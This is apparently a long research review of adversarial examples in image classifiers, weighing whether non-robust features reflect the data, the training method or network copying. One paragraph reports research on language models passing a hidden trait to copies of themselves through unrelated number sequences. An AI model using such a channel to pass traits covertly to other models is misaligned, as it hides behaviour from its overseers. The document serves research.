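Wallace trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, reaching an accuracy of 62.5% on the training images and 63.1% on the test images. He relabeled all 50,000 training images with its predictions and discarded those it had classified correctly. The remaining 18,768 images were unaltered but all mislabeled. A new ResNet-18, trained only on these images from fresh random weights, classified 49.7% of the clean test images correctly.

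The mistakes can teach the right classes because they come from rules that are often right. Engstrom and colleagues give the example of a moderately accurate network that associates green backgrounds with frogs and therefore calls a horse on grass a frog. A second network trained on that mistake will also associate green with frogs, which helps it recognize real frogs.

Wallace's second experiment used images from an unrelated task. He trained a small network on MNIST digits to 99.1% accuracy and had it label the images in Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small grayscale pictures of clothes. The labels, such as "8" for a dress, make no sense to a person. A new network trained only on the labeled clothes reached 91.04% accuracy on real digits, and 94.5% when Wallace first rescaled the clothing images to match the brightness statistics of the digits.

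Wallace also built a miniature version of the relabeling experiment, with 32 random points in a square, each labeled by coin flip. A small network learned all 32 labels. He perturbed the points by up to 0.12 in each coordinate, kept the perturbed points that changed the network's answer, and trained a new network on them with the wrong answers as labels. The new network gave the original label for 23 of the 32 original points. Guessing would do that well only about 1% of the time, though this is a single run. Since the labels were random, no pattern in the data could predict the label of a fresh point, so the new network could only have learned something about the first network.

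Wallace sees the relabeling experiment as a case of distillation, which means training one network on the outputs of another. He reasons that the source model classifies each perturbed dog image as "frog", so the labels in the training set are that model's outputs.

### Where the information travels

In his experiments with photographs and clothes, Wallace left the images alone and used the first network to label them, so everything the second network learned about the first came through the labels. In the relabeling experiment, Ilyas and colleagues drew the labels at random or set them by a fixed rule. They could have written down every label before training the source model, so the labels contain no information about it. The new network could therefore learn about the source model only through the perturbations.

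Wallace showed that distillation can work without perturbations, but in the relabeling experiment only the perturbations could carry the information. Part of his objection still stands, because the perturbations carry information about a network and perhaps only indirectly about photographs.

Engstrom and colleagues replied that their results hold when the new network has a different architecture from the source model, so the new network can't be recovering the source model's weights. It could only be learning to use the same features, as they had originally claimed. They added, as in their World 1 argument, that copying useless features would not make a network accurate.

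Engstrom and colleagues also questioned whether a network's predictions are enough to recover it. For a linear classifier with $d$ inputs, $d+1$ random points labeled by the classifier can be enough. Deep networks are far more flexible, and Engstrom and colleagues cite Milli and colleagues, who could not reconstruct a ResNet-18 from its predictions on random noise. Nakkiran's non-transferable images are better evidence, because the source model gives nearly all of them their assigned label, yet networks trained on them failed on clean images.

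This last reply defeats the simple version of the objection, in which any set of images labeled consistently with the source model would work. Someone who favors the distillation explanation can still argue that some images reveal more about a network than others, and that Nakkiran's images happen to probe parts of the source model that a new network cannot pick up. But that person then has to explain why PGD images reveal more. Ilyas and colleagues' explanation is that PGD changes patterns that other networks can also learn to use.

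### A theory of learning from perturbations

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out a case in which one can follow the copying line by line. They consider two classes, $y = \pm 1$, and a network with one hidden layer, trained without limit of time. They assume that the training images $x_n$ are nearly at right angles to one another, so that no two of them overlap much. Under these conditions an earlier theorem by Frei and colleagues applies, and the trained network decides by the sign of

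$$f(z) = \sum_{n} \lambda_n\, y_n\, (x_n \cdot z)$$

Here $z$ is the image to classify and the $\lambda_n$ are positive weights. Each training image counts toward its own class in proportion to how much it overlaps with $z$.

The most effective attack on this rule moves an image along $q = \sum_n \lambda_n y_n x_n$, the sum of the training images of one class minus the sum of those of the other. A perturbation toward the target $t$ is therefore $\epsilon\, t\, q/\|q\|$. It consists entirely of training images, but so many are combined that it looks like noise.

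Now give each perturbed image its target $t_n$ as a label and train a second network on the result. If the perturbed images are still nearly at right angles, the second network decides by the sign of

$$g(z) = \underbrace{\frac{\sum_n \lambda'_n\, t_n\, (x_n \cdot z)}{\sum_n \lambda'_n}}_{\text{pictures with new labels}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{\epsilon}{\|q\|}\, f(z)}_{\text{copy of the first network}}$$

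The second network copies the first because the target $t_n$ appears in both the perturbation and the label, and these two factors multiply to $t_n^2 = 1$. Training on any relabeled image therefore moves the second network toward the same function $f$, whatever the image's target. When the targets are random, the contributions of the original images point in different directions and mostly cancel.

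With $N$ training images of $d$ pixel values each, and a test image that overlaps slightly with all of them, the picture term is at most of order $d/N$ and the copy is of order $d/\sqrt{N}$, so with enough images the copy determines the answer. By the main theorem, with random targets and as $N$ and $d$ grow, the two networks agree with probability at least 99.99%, except on inputs that closely resemble a few training images and have little overlap with the rest.

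This proof covers random targets, the version of the experiment that is open to leakage. With only two classes, shifted targets mean $t_n = -y_n$, and the picture term no longer cancels. Take the simplest case, where all training images have length $R$, are exactly at right angles and have equal weights, and write $S$ for $\sum_n y_n (x_n \cdot z)$. Then

$$g(z) = -\frac{S}{N} + \frac{\epsilon\, S}{R\sqrt{N}}$$

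The effect of copying the first network dominates only if $\epsilon$ is larger than $R/\sqrt{N}$. But the theorem requires $\epsilon$ to be well below that value, because larger perturbations, all along the same line, would make the relabeled images overlap too much. Within this range, the second network would therefore give clean images the opposite of their correct labels. Kumano and colleagues consider flipped labels only in an appendix, where they also assume that ordinary classifiers concentrate on non-robust features.

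Their experiments with deeper networks went better than that calculation would suggest. These are the accuracies on clean test images for L2 perturbations:

| Dataset | Random targets | Shifted targets | Perturbations on pure noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 92.9% | 38.4% | 27.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 54.8% | 25.1% | 30.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 77.1% | 42.8% | 10.2% |

Shifted targets greatly lowered accuracy, as expected from the theory, but left it far above 10%. When the attack could change only a few pixels, the visible shapes outweighed the attack's changes on the two simpler datasets, and accuracy with shifted targets was 0.71% on MNIST and 1.31% on Fashion-MNIST.

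For the column on the right, Kumano and colleagues added the perturbations to random noise instead of photographs and labeled the images at random. This removes other useful information, such as a real horse in the background of a frog picture labeled "horse". Networks still learned something about digits and clothes, but nothing about CIFAR-10. Kumano and colleagues suggest that noise may be too different from natural images for the network to learn anything from it that carries over. However, Ilyas and colleagues also ran their activation-matching procedure, which has no fixed budget, starting from noise, and a network trained on the resulting CIFAR-10 set reached 45.6%.

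### Copying a network that had nothing to teach

The strongest evidence for Wallace's side comes from an experiment that Kumano and colleagues ran to confirm their theorem. They trained a network on random noise with coin-flip labels, computed perturbations on it, added them to fresh noise images with random targets, and trained a second network on the result. With 10,000 input values and 10,000 noise images, the second network gave the coin-flip label for 99% of the first network's training data, none of which it had seen. When the noise images had no perturbations, it gave the coin-flip label for 50%.

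The labels in this experiment were coin flips, which nothing in the data could predict, so the perturbations contained what the first network had memorized, not class features. Wallace's much smaller experiment, with 32 points, had suggested the same. Kumano and colleagues, however, present results of this kind as support for the view that perturbations contain class features.

*Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) removes the most artificial assumption, so the training images no longer need to be at right angles to each other and may come from any distribution. The attack is an ordinary single gradient step of any size, and training can stop at any time. In exchange, the hidden layer must be so wide that training barely changes any single neuron. The required width grows with the square of the number of input values. For CIFAR-10,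 that square is about 9.4 million before counting other factors, although around 100 neurons were enough in the paper's tests on simple artificial data.

The perturbation is again a weighted sum of training images plus a remainder, but images that resemble the perturbed one now get larger weights. The main theorem uses a simplified formula for each of the two networks. If both formulas give the same clear answer for an input, the actual networks will very probably agree on that input too. This guarantee is weaker than it may seem, because the formulas' agreement is assumed, not proved. The formulas do agree clearly when an input overlaps consistently with the training data, positively with the images of one class and negatively with those of the other. This is more likely when the data have clear classes, so whether the copying works depends partly on the data.

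Kumano and colleagues say they consider only whether the second network can mimic the first, not whether the first classifies its training data perfectly. Their theory supports both sides of the 2019 dispute. It confirms Wallace's description of the relabeling experiment as copying, but it also confirms that the copying works through the perturbations, since the labels in the proof are random. The theory covers only shallow networks and treats whole training images as the features, so it doesn't explain the more abstract patterns that deep networks learn.

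### A copy without predictive perturbations

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) offers a different explanation, in which the perturbations need not resemble anything in the data. It starts from the common idea that natural images lie on a thin sheet within the space of all possible pixel values. In this model, a trained network's decision boundary runs close to the sheet, passing slightly below it at the cat images and slightly above it at the guacamole images, the other class in the paper's example.

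In a simple example, the sheet of natural images lies at height 0 and the boundary lies at height $-\epsilon$ under the cats. An attack pushes a cat down to $-2\epsilon$, and the experimenter labels it "guacamole". A new network has to place its boundary above the moved cat. If it leaves the same gap as before, its boundary ends up at $-\epsilon$, where the first network had it, and a clean cat at height 0 is on the cat side. Since all natural images have the same height, height alone cannot distinguish their classes. The new network would be accurate even though the perturbations were useless as features, contrary to what Engstrom and colleagues argued.

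The explanation's weak point is the size of the gap, because no relabeled image near the clean cats prevents the new network from putting its boundary much higher and classifying all those cats as guacamole. To account for the gap's size, *The Dimpled Manifold Model* relies on a theory of training in which the boundary first settles along the sheet of shifted images and then bends away from it by about $\epsilon$.

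Two results are hard to explain with this account. Fowl and colleagues removed every cat picture from their relabeled set, so the boundary had no perturbed cat pictures to bend around, and the new network still recognized cats. Networks trained on perturbed noise also scored about 30% on digits and clothes without seeing anything close to natural images. Both results make sense if the perturbations themselves carry information about the class. The geometry could still contribute to the accuracy on full relabeled sets, but nobody has measured by how much.

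### When copying needs the same starting weights

Research on language models has turned up a kind of copying that really does seem private to one network. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, prompted a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a second copy of the same original model on the numbers, and its stated preference for owls rose substantially, though the numbers have nothing to do with owls. The effect disappeared when the second model came from a different base model. Numbers from GPT-4.1 nano influenced GPT-4.1 nano but not Qwen2.5. (GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did influence each other, probably because both descend from the same partly trained model.)

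Cloud and colleagues also proved that a small enough training step on any output of the first model moves the second model toward the first, provided that both started from the same weights. To demonstrate this on MNIST, they gave a digit classifier a few extra outputs with no assigned meaning, then trained a second network with the same starting weights to match only those outputs. With three extra outputs, the second network classified more than half of the test digits correctly, according to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026). *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the networks need the same starting weights because training on similar data does not by itself produce the internal structures that connect such outputs to a trait, so both networks must have these structures from the start.

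In the relabeling experiment, the new networks start from fresh random weights and often have a different architecture from the source model. The theorem for wide networks also assumes independent starting weights. So a network can learn from whatever the perturbations carry without sharing the source model's starting weights or architecture.

This contrast doesn't isolate the effect of the starting weights, because the outputs differ too. An extra output that corresponds to no class has meaning only relative to a particular network's weights, while "frog" refers to the same class for both networks. Wallace's clothing experiment shows how much this difference can matter. Its inputs were as unrelated to digits as the numbers were to owls, but the labels were digit classes, and the copying worked from fresh random weights.

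### From a copied function to a predictive pattern

Copying alone would not make a network accurate on new photographs. In the coin-flip experiment, the second network could reproduce the labels that the first had memorized, but neither could have predicted the label of a new noise image. The network trained on relabeled images classified 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, although neither it nor the source model had seen them before. It had therefore copied a function that works on new natural images.

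Such a function is a useful feature under the 2019 definition. The shifted labels and Goh's measurement make it very unlikely that the accuracy came from robust features. The same network can therefore have copied the source model and learned useful non-robust features, so Wallace's objection doesn't refute the claim that these features are predictive.

It does weaken a stronger interpretation, in which the perturbation toward "frog" is itself a faint version of something found in frog photographs. That interpretation is correct in the two-layer theory, because the perturbation there is made of training images, but it remains a conjecture for deep networks. The perturbation is computed from the source model's gradients, and the experiment shows only that another network can learn a working rule from it.

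The experiment also doesn't show that other networks would have found that rule for themselves. Suppose that frogs in photographs have two faint patterns, A and B, that the source model learned A, and that most networks learn B. A network trained on the relabeled images could use only A to predict the label, so it could learn A and would then recognize frogs. But an attack that manipulates A would not fool the networks that rely on B. Evidence that separately trained networks respond to the same pattern has to come from transfer.

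Shared mistakes could also be a sign of copying. A standard CIFAR-10 network with 95.25% accuracy gets about 475 of the 10,000 test images wrong. If a network trained on its relabeled images repeats those wrong answers more often than an equally accurate network trained on photographs, it has learned the first network's quirks as well as useful patterns. Wallace's half-trained network would be a better subject because it made about 3,700 mistakes on the same test.

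## Are the shared features properties of the data or products of the training method?

Two separately trained networks may respond to the same pattern because photographs contain it, or because people train most classifiers in similar ways. The 2019 definition of a non-robust feature seems to support the first explanation, since it refers only to images, labels and allowed changes. But Nakkiran and Goh each showed that the definition includes functions that have little to do with fragile patterns in photographs.

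### A definition that admits too much

Nakkiran calls the definition vacuous because it gives every distribution of images some non-robust features. He points out that any robust feature $f$ has a non-robust counterpart $f'$ that agrees with it on all the data. Suppose $f$ measures how truck-like the visible shape is. Let $f'$ equal $f$ on ordinary photographs and $-f$ on any image overlaid with a faint checkerboard, which no camera would produce. On photographs $f'$ is exactly as useful as $f$, but an attacker can flip its sign by adding the checkerboard.

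The two functions in this example differ only where there are no photographs, so no property of trucks has become fragile. Whether $f'$ matters therefore depends on whether a network would ever learn it. Nakkiran wanted an intrinsic definition, one that depends on the geometry of the data distribution and not on the family of classifiers or the particular training sample, but he knew of no satisfactory one.

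Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, reached a similar conclusion with features that are weighted sums of pixels, $f(x) = a \cdot x / \sigma_a$, where $\sigma_a$ is the standard deviation of $a \cdot x$ over the data. An attack shifts such a feature by the same amount on every image, so its usefulness under an L2 budget splits into two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} y f(x+\delta)\Big] = \mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] - \epsilon\,\frac{\|a\|}{\sigma_a}$$

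The second term is large when the images vary little along $a$. Goh broke the truck and frog images of CIFAR-10 into their singular vectors, which are patterns that vary independently of one another, and plotted both terms for each. Fine-grained patterns were less useful and less robust than coarse ones. No single pattern was clearly both useful and fragile, so he combined patterns to build features that were.

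One of his constructions adds up all the fragile patterns, each with the sign that points toward the correct class. The sum resembles the average of 10,000 faint signals in Tsipras and colleagues' toy problem, and it is what most people mean by non-robust features.

His other construction mixes a useful robust pattern with a useless fragile one. In the illustration below, the images have a standard deviation of 5 along the robust pattern and 0.05 along the fragile one, and the budget is 0.5. The mixture gives the robust pattern a weight of 0.1 and the fragile one 0.9.

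| Feature | $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)]$ | The same under the worst allowed change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Useful robust pattern | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Useless fragile pattern | 0 | −10 |
| Mixture | 0.60 | −0.30 |

The mixture is almost as useful as the robust pattern because its fragile, useless part hardly varies in natural images. It still counts as non-robust because the best attack on it moves the fragile part by about ten standard deviations and the robust part by about 1% of its standard deviation.

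Engstrom and colleagues agreed that their definition allows such mixtures. But networks trained on the shifted-target set did not fail on clean photographs, as they would have if attacks changed only the useless parts. The same reasoning applies to the checkerboard function, since the checkerboard is the same whichever class the attacker targets.

Some of what an attack changes could still be useless, though. Goh was surprised that the experiment separates cases that the definition treats as the same, and he described finding a definition that separates them as an open problem. Until there is one, the experiment serves as the definition, and it involves particular networks trained in a particular way. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* openly accepts this, arguing that the dataset alone does not determine the features, because they also depend on how a network processes the input.

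### Fragile networks from robust data

Nakkiran also built a dataset that he argues has no non-robust features under any reasonable intrinsic definition. Each image is the size of a CIFAR-10 image and either all black (pixel values near −1) or all white (near +1). Random noise shifts each pixel by up to 0.1, and 10% of the labels are wrong.

A classifier that adds up the pixel values is extremely robust here. Every white pixel is at least 0.9, so no change smaller than 0.9 per pixel can make the sum negative. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it matched 99.9% of the labels, so it had memorized nearly all the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel then reversed its answer on almost every test image.

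Memorizing wrong labels makes some fragility unavoidable. Two white images differ by at most 0.2 at any pixel, and the network has learned to call about 500 white training images "black", so every white test image is within 0.2 of an image the network calls "black". The observed distance of 0.01 is twenty times smaller, so the way this network fits the wrong labels must add further fragility. The same network was robust after a single pass through the training images, before it had memorized the wrong labels.

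The squares show that a network can be fragile even when the distribution can be classified easily and very robustly. Engstrom and colleagues concluded that the dataset matters, since standard networks do not become fragile on the squares without label noise or overfitting. The two conclusions are compatible because "the data" can mean the distribution or the sample. The wrong labels are a property of the 10,000 training images, and a new sample would have errors on different images.

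Nakkiran did not report whether attacks on the squares transfer. Two networks trained on the same 10,000 images have memorized the same errors, so they could plausibly share some fragile directions. Networks trained on separate samples would have no errors in common, so any transfer between them would have to come from their design or training. Targeted attacks would add no information, since there is only one wrong class. The experiment therefore shows how fragility can arise without predictive fragile patterns, but it does not give an alternative explanation of why separately trained networks predict the same wrong class.

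### What gradient descent adds

Theoretical work on small networks offers an explanation of transfer in which the training method plays a large part. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) studies data that fall into $k$ well-separated clusters, each belonging to one of two classes. The networks have one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, and are trained by gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

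They proved that training produces networks that classify new examples well but can be fooled by small changes to the input, even though much more robust networks exist for the same data. The damaging change depends only on the data distribution, not on the test example or the particular trained network, so it transfers between all networks that training produces.

In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) studied such training in a closely related setting, where the cluster centers are at right angles to one another. They found that each hidden unit learns roughly the average of one class's cluster centers instead of specializing in a single cluster.

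An example shows why averaging is fragile. Suppose the inputs have 10,000 values and there are 100 clusters, 50 in each class, with centers of length 100. An input at the center of one positive cluster has an overlap of 200 with the average of the positive centers and zero with the average of the negative centers. Now subtract 1% of every positive center from the input and add 1% of every negative center. The 50 small changes in each class add up, so the first overlap falls to 100 and the second rises to 100. A slightly larger change of the same kind would switch the network's answer.

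That change has a length of only 10, while the nearest center of the other class is about 141 away. It would barely affect the output of a network with a separate unit for each cluster, because the input still contains 99% of its own center and 1% of any other.

In this model, the attack manipulates a useful non-robust feature. The difference between the two class averages predicts the label, and a small change to the input reverses that prediction. The clusters come from the data, but the networks share this fragile way of using them because gradient descent averages the clusters. The feature therefore cannot be attributed to the data or the training method alone.

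The theory also predicts that finer labels would remove the fragility. Li, Pan and colleagues proved that if the labels name the individual clusters instead of the two classes, the same kind of training on the same images learns the clusters separately and produces a network whose robustness is of the best possible order. Experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 also found that finer labels made networks more robust. *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2024) reaches a robust solution with a modified ReLU unit instead of finer labels.

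These proofs concern shallow networks and very tidy data, so they show only what is possible. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022), an earlier proof about robustness on the training images themselves, ends with its authors' broader belief that this training bias causes adversarial examples in general.

Experiments with a different task give some support to the idea that training can produce fragile features that are not useful for the task. Lau, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification*, studied small networks that learn what one class looks like and flag everything else. These networks also learned fragile features, such as texture, but these did not always help.

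### The same images, other training methods

If non-robust features are simply there in the photographs, networks trained in quite different ways might be expected to use them too. Ang Li and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. Besides ordinary supervised training, which uses labels, they tried three self-supervised methods, which do not:

- Contrastive learning teaches a network to respond similarly to two altered copies of one picture and differently to different pictures.
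- Masked image modeling hides patches of a picture and trains the network to fill them in.
- Diffusion models learn to remove noise that the experimenter has added.

Each method produces an encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers. To get a classifier, the researchers freeze the encoder and fit a linear probe, a single layer of weighted sums that predicts the class from those numbers.

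They built their non-robust images by applying the activation-matching procedure of Ilyas and colleagues to a supervised network, but limited the change to an L2 norm of 0.5. They made the robust images with the same procedure, using an adversarially trained network and no limit on the change. They trained encoders on each set, fitted the probes on the same set, and tested on clean photographs.

Their measure, relative usefulness, is the resulting accuracy divided by the same method's accuracy with ordinary images. The table gives the worst score among the four methods. Tiny-ImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

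| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robust | 0.791 | 0.672 |
| Non-robust | 0.307 | 0.134 |

On Tiny-ImageNet, the non-robust images scored 0.645 with supervised training but only 0.141 with a diffusion model. Ang Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one training method. They compare these features to a backdoor, a meaningless pattern that someone plants in training images so that a network associates it with a class.

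The comparison has an important limit. A network that has learned only a planted pattern cannot classify clean photographs, because they lack the pattern. Supervised networks trained on non-robust images classify clean photographs well, so whatever they learned is present in those photographs and predicts their labels, though it may be a shortcut.

The low scores are also above what guessing would give. A contrastive encoder in another of their CIFAR-10 tests was 78.5% accurate after ordinary training, so guessing would give it a relative score of about 0.13. Contrastive learning on the non-robust images scored 0.433, or roughly 34% accuracy. On Tiny-ImageNet, guessing is right 0.5% of the time, so the score of 0.134 is far above chance for any encoder that works reasonably well.

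The same work also weakens an argument that the features are properties of the data. Engstrom and colleagues had cited the robust images as proof that changing only the dataset can make networks robust. Ang Li and colleagues tested this with AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks, at an L-infinity budget of 4/255. Supervised networks trained on robust images kept about 12% accuracy, and the worst of the four training methods kept 0.23%. If robustness depended only on the images, more of it should have survived the change of training method.

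### What a linear probe can detect

Whether low scores show that these are "not real features" depends on how the images were made. A non-robust image looks like the randomly chosen picture it started from, but its label belongs to a different picture. An encoder could represent the visible content perfectly and the probe would still do no better than guessing, because the visible content is unrelated to the label. The probe can score well only if the encoder preserves the faint perturbation.

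Supervised training strongly favors learning the perturbation, since only the perturbation predicts the labels. Self-supervised encoders are trained without labels. Masked image modeling, for example, trains the encoder to predict pixel values accurately, and on CIFAR-10 a perturbation of length 0.5 accounts for only about a thousandth of the variation in those values. Contrastive learning usually crops and recolors the images and trains the encoder to ignore these changes, which may also erase part of the perturbation.

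The robust images, by contrast, were constructed with no limit on the change, so their visible content matches their labels and any encoder that represents visible content will pass. Some of the gap between 0.791 and 0.307 therefore reflects how noticeable the signal is, not whether it predicts the class.

Ang Li and colleagues also ran the experiment in the other direction, with results that this objection cannot fully explain. They built non-robust CIFAR-10 images from self-supervised encoders, starting from random noise, and trained all four kinds of network on them. These are the accuracies on clean photographs:

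| Images built from | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked | Diffusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contrastive encoder | 18.7% | 60.0% | 10.1% | 13.7% |
| Masked-image encoder | 12.0% | 21.7% | 22.2% | 15.5% |
| Diffusion model | 14.1% | 14.1% | 18.1% | 31.1% |

On every set, the most accurate learner was the one trained with the same method that produced the set. In the top row, the contrastive learner reached 60% although its encoder was trained without labels, while the supervised learner, which was trained with them, reached only 18.7%. When the images started from photographs instead of noise, the figures were 41.8% and 22.2%. So contrastive encoders can preserve some kinds of perturbation, and a supervised network can fail to learn from perturbations that are informative to a network trained another way. These results are better evidence for a real difference between training methods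 than the headline scores.

This evidence is still not decisive. Perturbations on noise are hard to learn from even when the training method stays the same. In experiments by Kumano and colleagues, supervised networks learned nothing about CIFAR-10 from them. The results in the lower two rows are weak throughout, which suggests that those images carried little information about the classes for any of the networks.

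All of these images came from matching or reconstruction, not from the targeted relabeling that produced the 43.7% result. A more direct test would be to train a self-supervised encoder on ordinary photographs, freeze it, fit a linear probe on a shifted-target set made with a supervised source model, and evaluate the probe on clean images. If the encoder had not learned the relevant patterns, the probe could learn only from visible shapes with wrong labels, and its accuracy would fall below chance. Accuracy well above chance would mean the encoder had found the same predictive patterns without labels. This test would also avoid the handicap described above, because the encoder would not have to learn from the perturbed images.

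### Attacks that cross between training methods

The shared features are also supposed to explain why attacks transfer. Ang Li and colleagues attacked classifiers built on all four kinds of encoder and tested the perturbed images on the others. Attacks transferred easily between three supervised architectures (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and Inception-V3) but poorly between training methods, even when a contrastive and a supervised network were both ResNet-50s.

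They measured transfer by the accuracy that the receiving model kept, which gives only an upper bound on targeted transfer. If a model still classifies 70% of the perturbed images correctly, it can have assigned at most 30% to the attacker's target class. A large loss of accuracy would not show whether the errors matched that class.

The barrier also depends on the details of the attack. In a separate test, Ang Li and colleagues perturbed CIFAR-10 images to raise the contrastive loss and measured how well a classifier still recognized them:

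| Attack | Accuracy afterward |
| --- | --- |
| None | 78.5% |
| Full contrastive loss, as used in training | 70.3% |
| The same without image alterations or the extra output layers | 59.8% |
| Pushing the encoder's response away from its response to the clean image | 33.2% |
| Ordinary attack on a supervised classifier | 0.8% |

An attack using the full contrastive loss seems to barely reduce classification accuracy, while a simpler attack that also uses no labels removes more than half of it. Ang Li and colleagues themselves conclude that the distinction between the methods is not absolute.

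Wu, Tan and colleagues (2025) found much more transfer from self-supervised networks to networks trained with labels in *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features*. They trained a generator, a network that outputs a perturbation for each image, to disrupt the internal features of a self-supervised transformer. One version used DINO, which learns by comparing altered copies of pictures, and the other used MAE, which learns by filling in hidden patches. They then tested the perturbed images on networks trained with labels. For comparison, the lower two rows show two older generator attacks, CDA and BIA, on a supervised transformer of the same design.

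| Perturbations built from | VGG-16 fooled | ResNet-50 fooled | Swin-B fooled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINO | 86.5% | 57.6% | 33.1% |
| MAE | 94.4% | 78.1% | 47.4% |
| Supervised transformer, CDA | 92.8% | 74.3% | 62.1% |
| Supervised transformer, BIA | 52.9% | 21.8% | 8.9% |

On the ResNet-50, the MAE version did slightly better than CDA, the stronger of the two supervised attacks, and the DINO version fell between CDA and BIA. The choice between CDA and BIA made a larger difference than the choice between a supervised and a self-supervised source. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that perturbations exploit shortcuts specific to one training method.

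However, the attack could change each value by up to ten brightness steps, compared with four in the AutoAttack tests of Ang Li and colleagues, and any wrong answer counted as a success. A perturbation of that size could damage visible texture that every network relies on. The result shows that the methods share weaknesses, but not whether they share features that point to a particular wrong class.

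Self-supervised encoders are also fragile when attacked directly. Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, attacked seven of them and a supervised network, and averaged the results over several attacks. ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.1% to 34.5% for the supervised network, from 74.6% to 40.5% for the most robust self-supervised one (MoCoV3) and from 75.3% to 32.6% for the least robust (SwAV). Training without labels modestly changes a network's fragility but does not remove it.

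Attacking an encoder directly can also steer the classifiers built on it to a chosen class. In *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) perturbed pictures until an encoder responded to them as it would to one selected image. Classifiers built on that encoder then usually gave the selected image's class, even when they were trained on a different dataset from the attacker's. When the attacker used CIFAR-10, the average success rate over ten encoders was 93% for classifiers of STL-10 photographs and 61% for classifiers of animals. But each classifier contained the attacked encoder, so these results don't show transfer between independently trained networks.

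Tests of transfer between newer encoders give mixed results. *Backbone is All You Need* (2026) examines detectors that distinguish real photographs from synthetic images, built on three large pretrained networks. Attacks transferred between the detectors based on CLIP, which learns from captioned pictures, and Swin about 56% of the time. Attacks from either of them fooled a detector based on DINOv2, a self-supervised encoder, only 8% to 10% of the time, but attacks computed on DINOv2 fooled the CLIP detector 31% of the time and the Swin detector 28%. If a lack of shared features were the only obstacle, the rates in the two directions should be closer, so the DINOv2 detector is probably also harder to fool.

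In *SPOOK*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) started from a white image and changed less than 1% of its individual color values by trial and error to make an encoder match the image to a chosen target among 1,000 classes. This worked for 94.1% of targets on a CLIP model and 85.8% on DINOv3. The images transferred only weakly between CLIP and DINOv3, and the paper describes them as specific to one model. Nearly blank images may behave differently from slightly altered photographs, so this result is only indirect evidence about ordinary adversarial perturbations.

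## If the features are shared, why do targeted attacks so often fail to transfer?

If two networks rely on the same fragile patterns, a perturbation that makes one classify an image as an ostrich should often make the other do the same. This seldom happens when there are many classes. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, a July 2026 study, tested this on 500 ImageNet-style photographs that all its networks classified correctly. Ten steps of targeted PGD on a standard ResNet-50, with an L-infinity budget of 16/255, produced the chosen class on that network for 99.4% of the images. The targeted transfer rate was 0.0% on each of three other standard networks: ConvNeXt-B (a newer convolutional design), ViT-B and Swin-B (both transformers, which process an image as a set of patches).

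Zero hits in 500 tries is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.6%, well above chance with a thousand classes. The images were probably also harder to attack than average, because photographs that every network gets right tend to be clear examples of their class. Still, if shared features explain transfer, there should be more hits than this, especially since Nakkiran's plain PGD reached its target on more than half of CIFAR-10 images when both networks had the same design.

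### Ways to share a feature and still miss the target

Ilyas and colleagues expected an adversarial example to transfer to any classifier that uses the same non-robust features "in a similar manner". Two networks can share features without using them similarly, and the prediction does not cover that case.

The networks may share only some features, so that the attack raises the target class's score in the receiving model but not by enough, as in the earlier example with one shared direction. They may also use the same features but weight them differently, so that the receiving model responds more to something else in the image. Or the attack may change the image mostly along directions that matter only to the source, even though shared directions are available. Having many classes makes all of this worse, because the target class has to outscore every other class in the receiving model, while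 the attack is optimized only to make it do so in the source.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) cites earlier work that attributes failed transfer to brittle, non-robust features, so the theory can again explain both success and failure. Separate evidence could come from changing the attack while keeping the networks fixed, or from changing the source model while keeping the receiving models fixed.

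### Changing the attack but not the networks

In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one from each class, with targets assigned randomly so that each class was the target exactly once. The budget was again 16/255, but the attack was stronger than plain PGD. At each of its 300 steps, it randomly resized and cropped the image, smoothed the gradient, and carried over part of the previous step.

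With a standard ResNet-50 as the source and cross-entropy as the loss, this attack reached its target on VGG-16 for 9.6% of images and on DenseNet-121 for 40.5%. When Springer and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with a loss that simply raises the target class's score before conversion to probabilities, the rates rose to 40.0% and 77.9%.

Both tests used the same source and receiving models, so any features the models shared were the same too. The attack therefore caused a large share of the misses under cross-entropy, about a third on VGG-16 and nearly two thirds on DenseNet-121. A likely reason is that cross-entropy pushes the rival classes' scores down, in total, exactly as hard as it pushes the target's score up. The downward push falls mostly on the classes to which the source still assigns high probability, and these may not be the target's main rivals in the receiving model.

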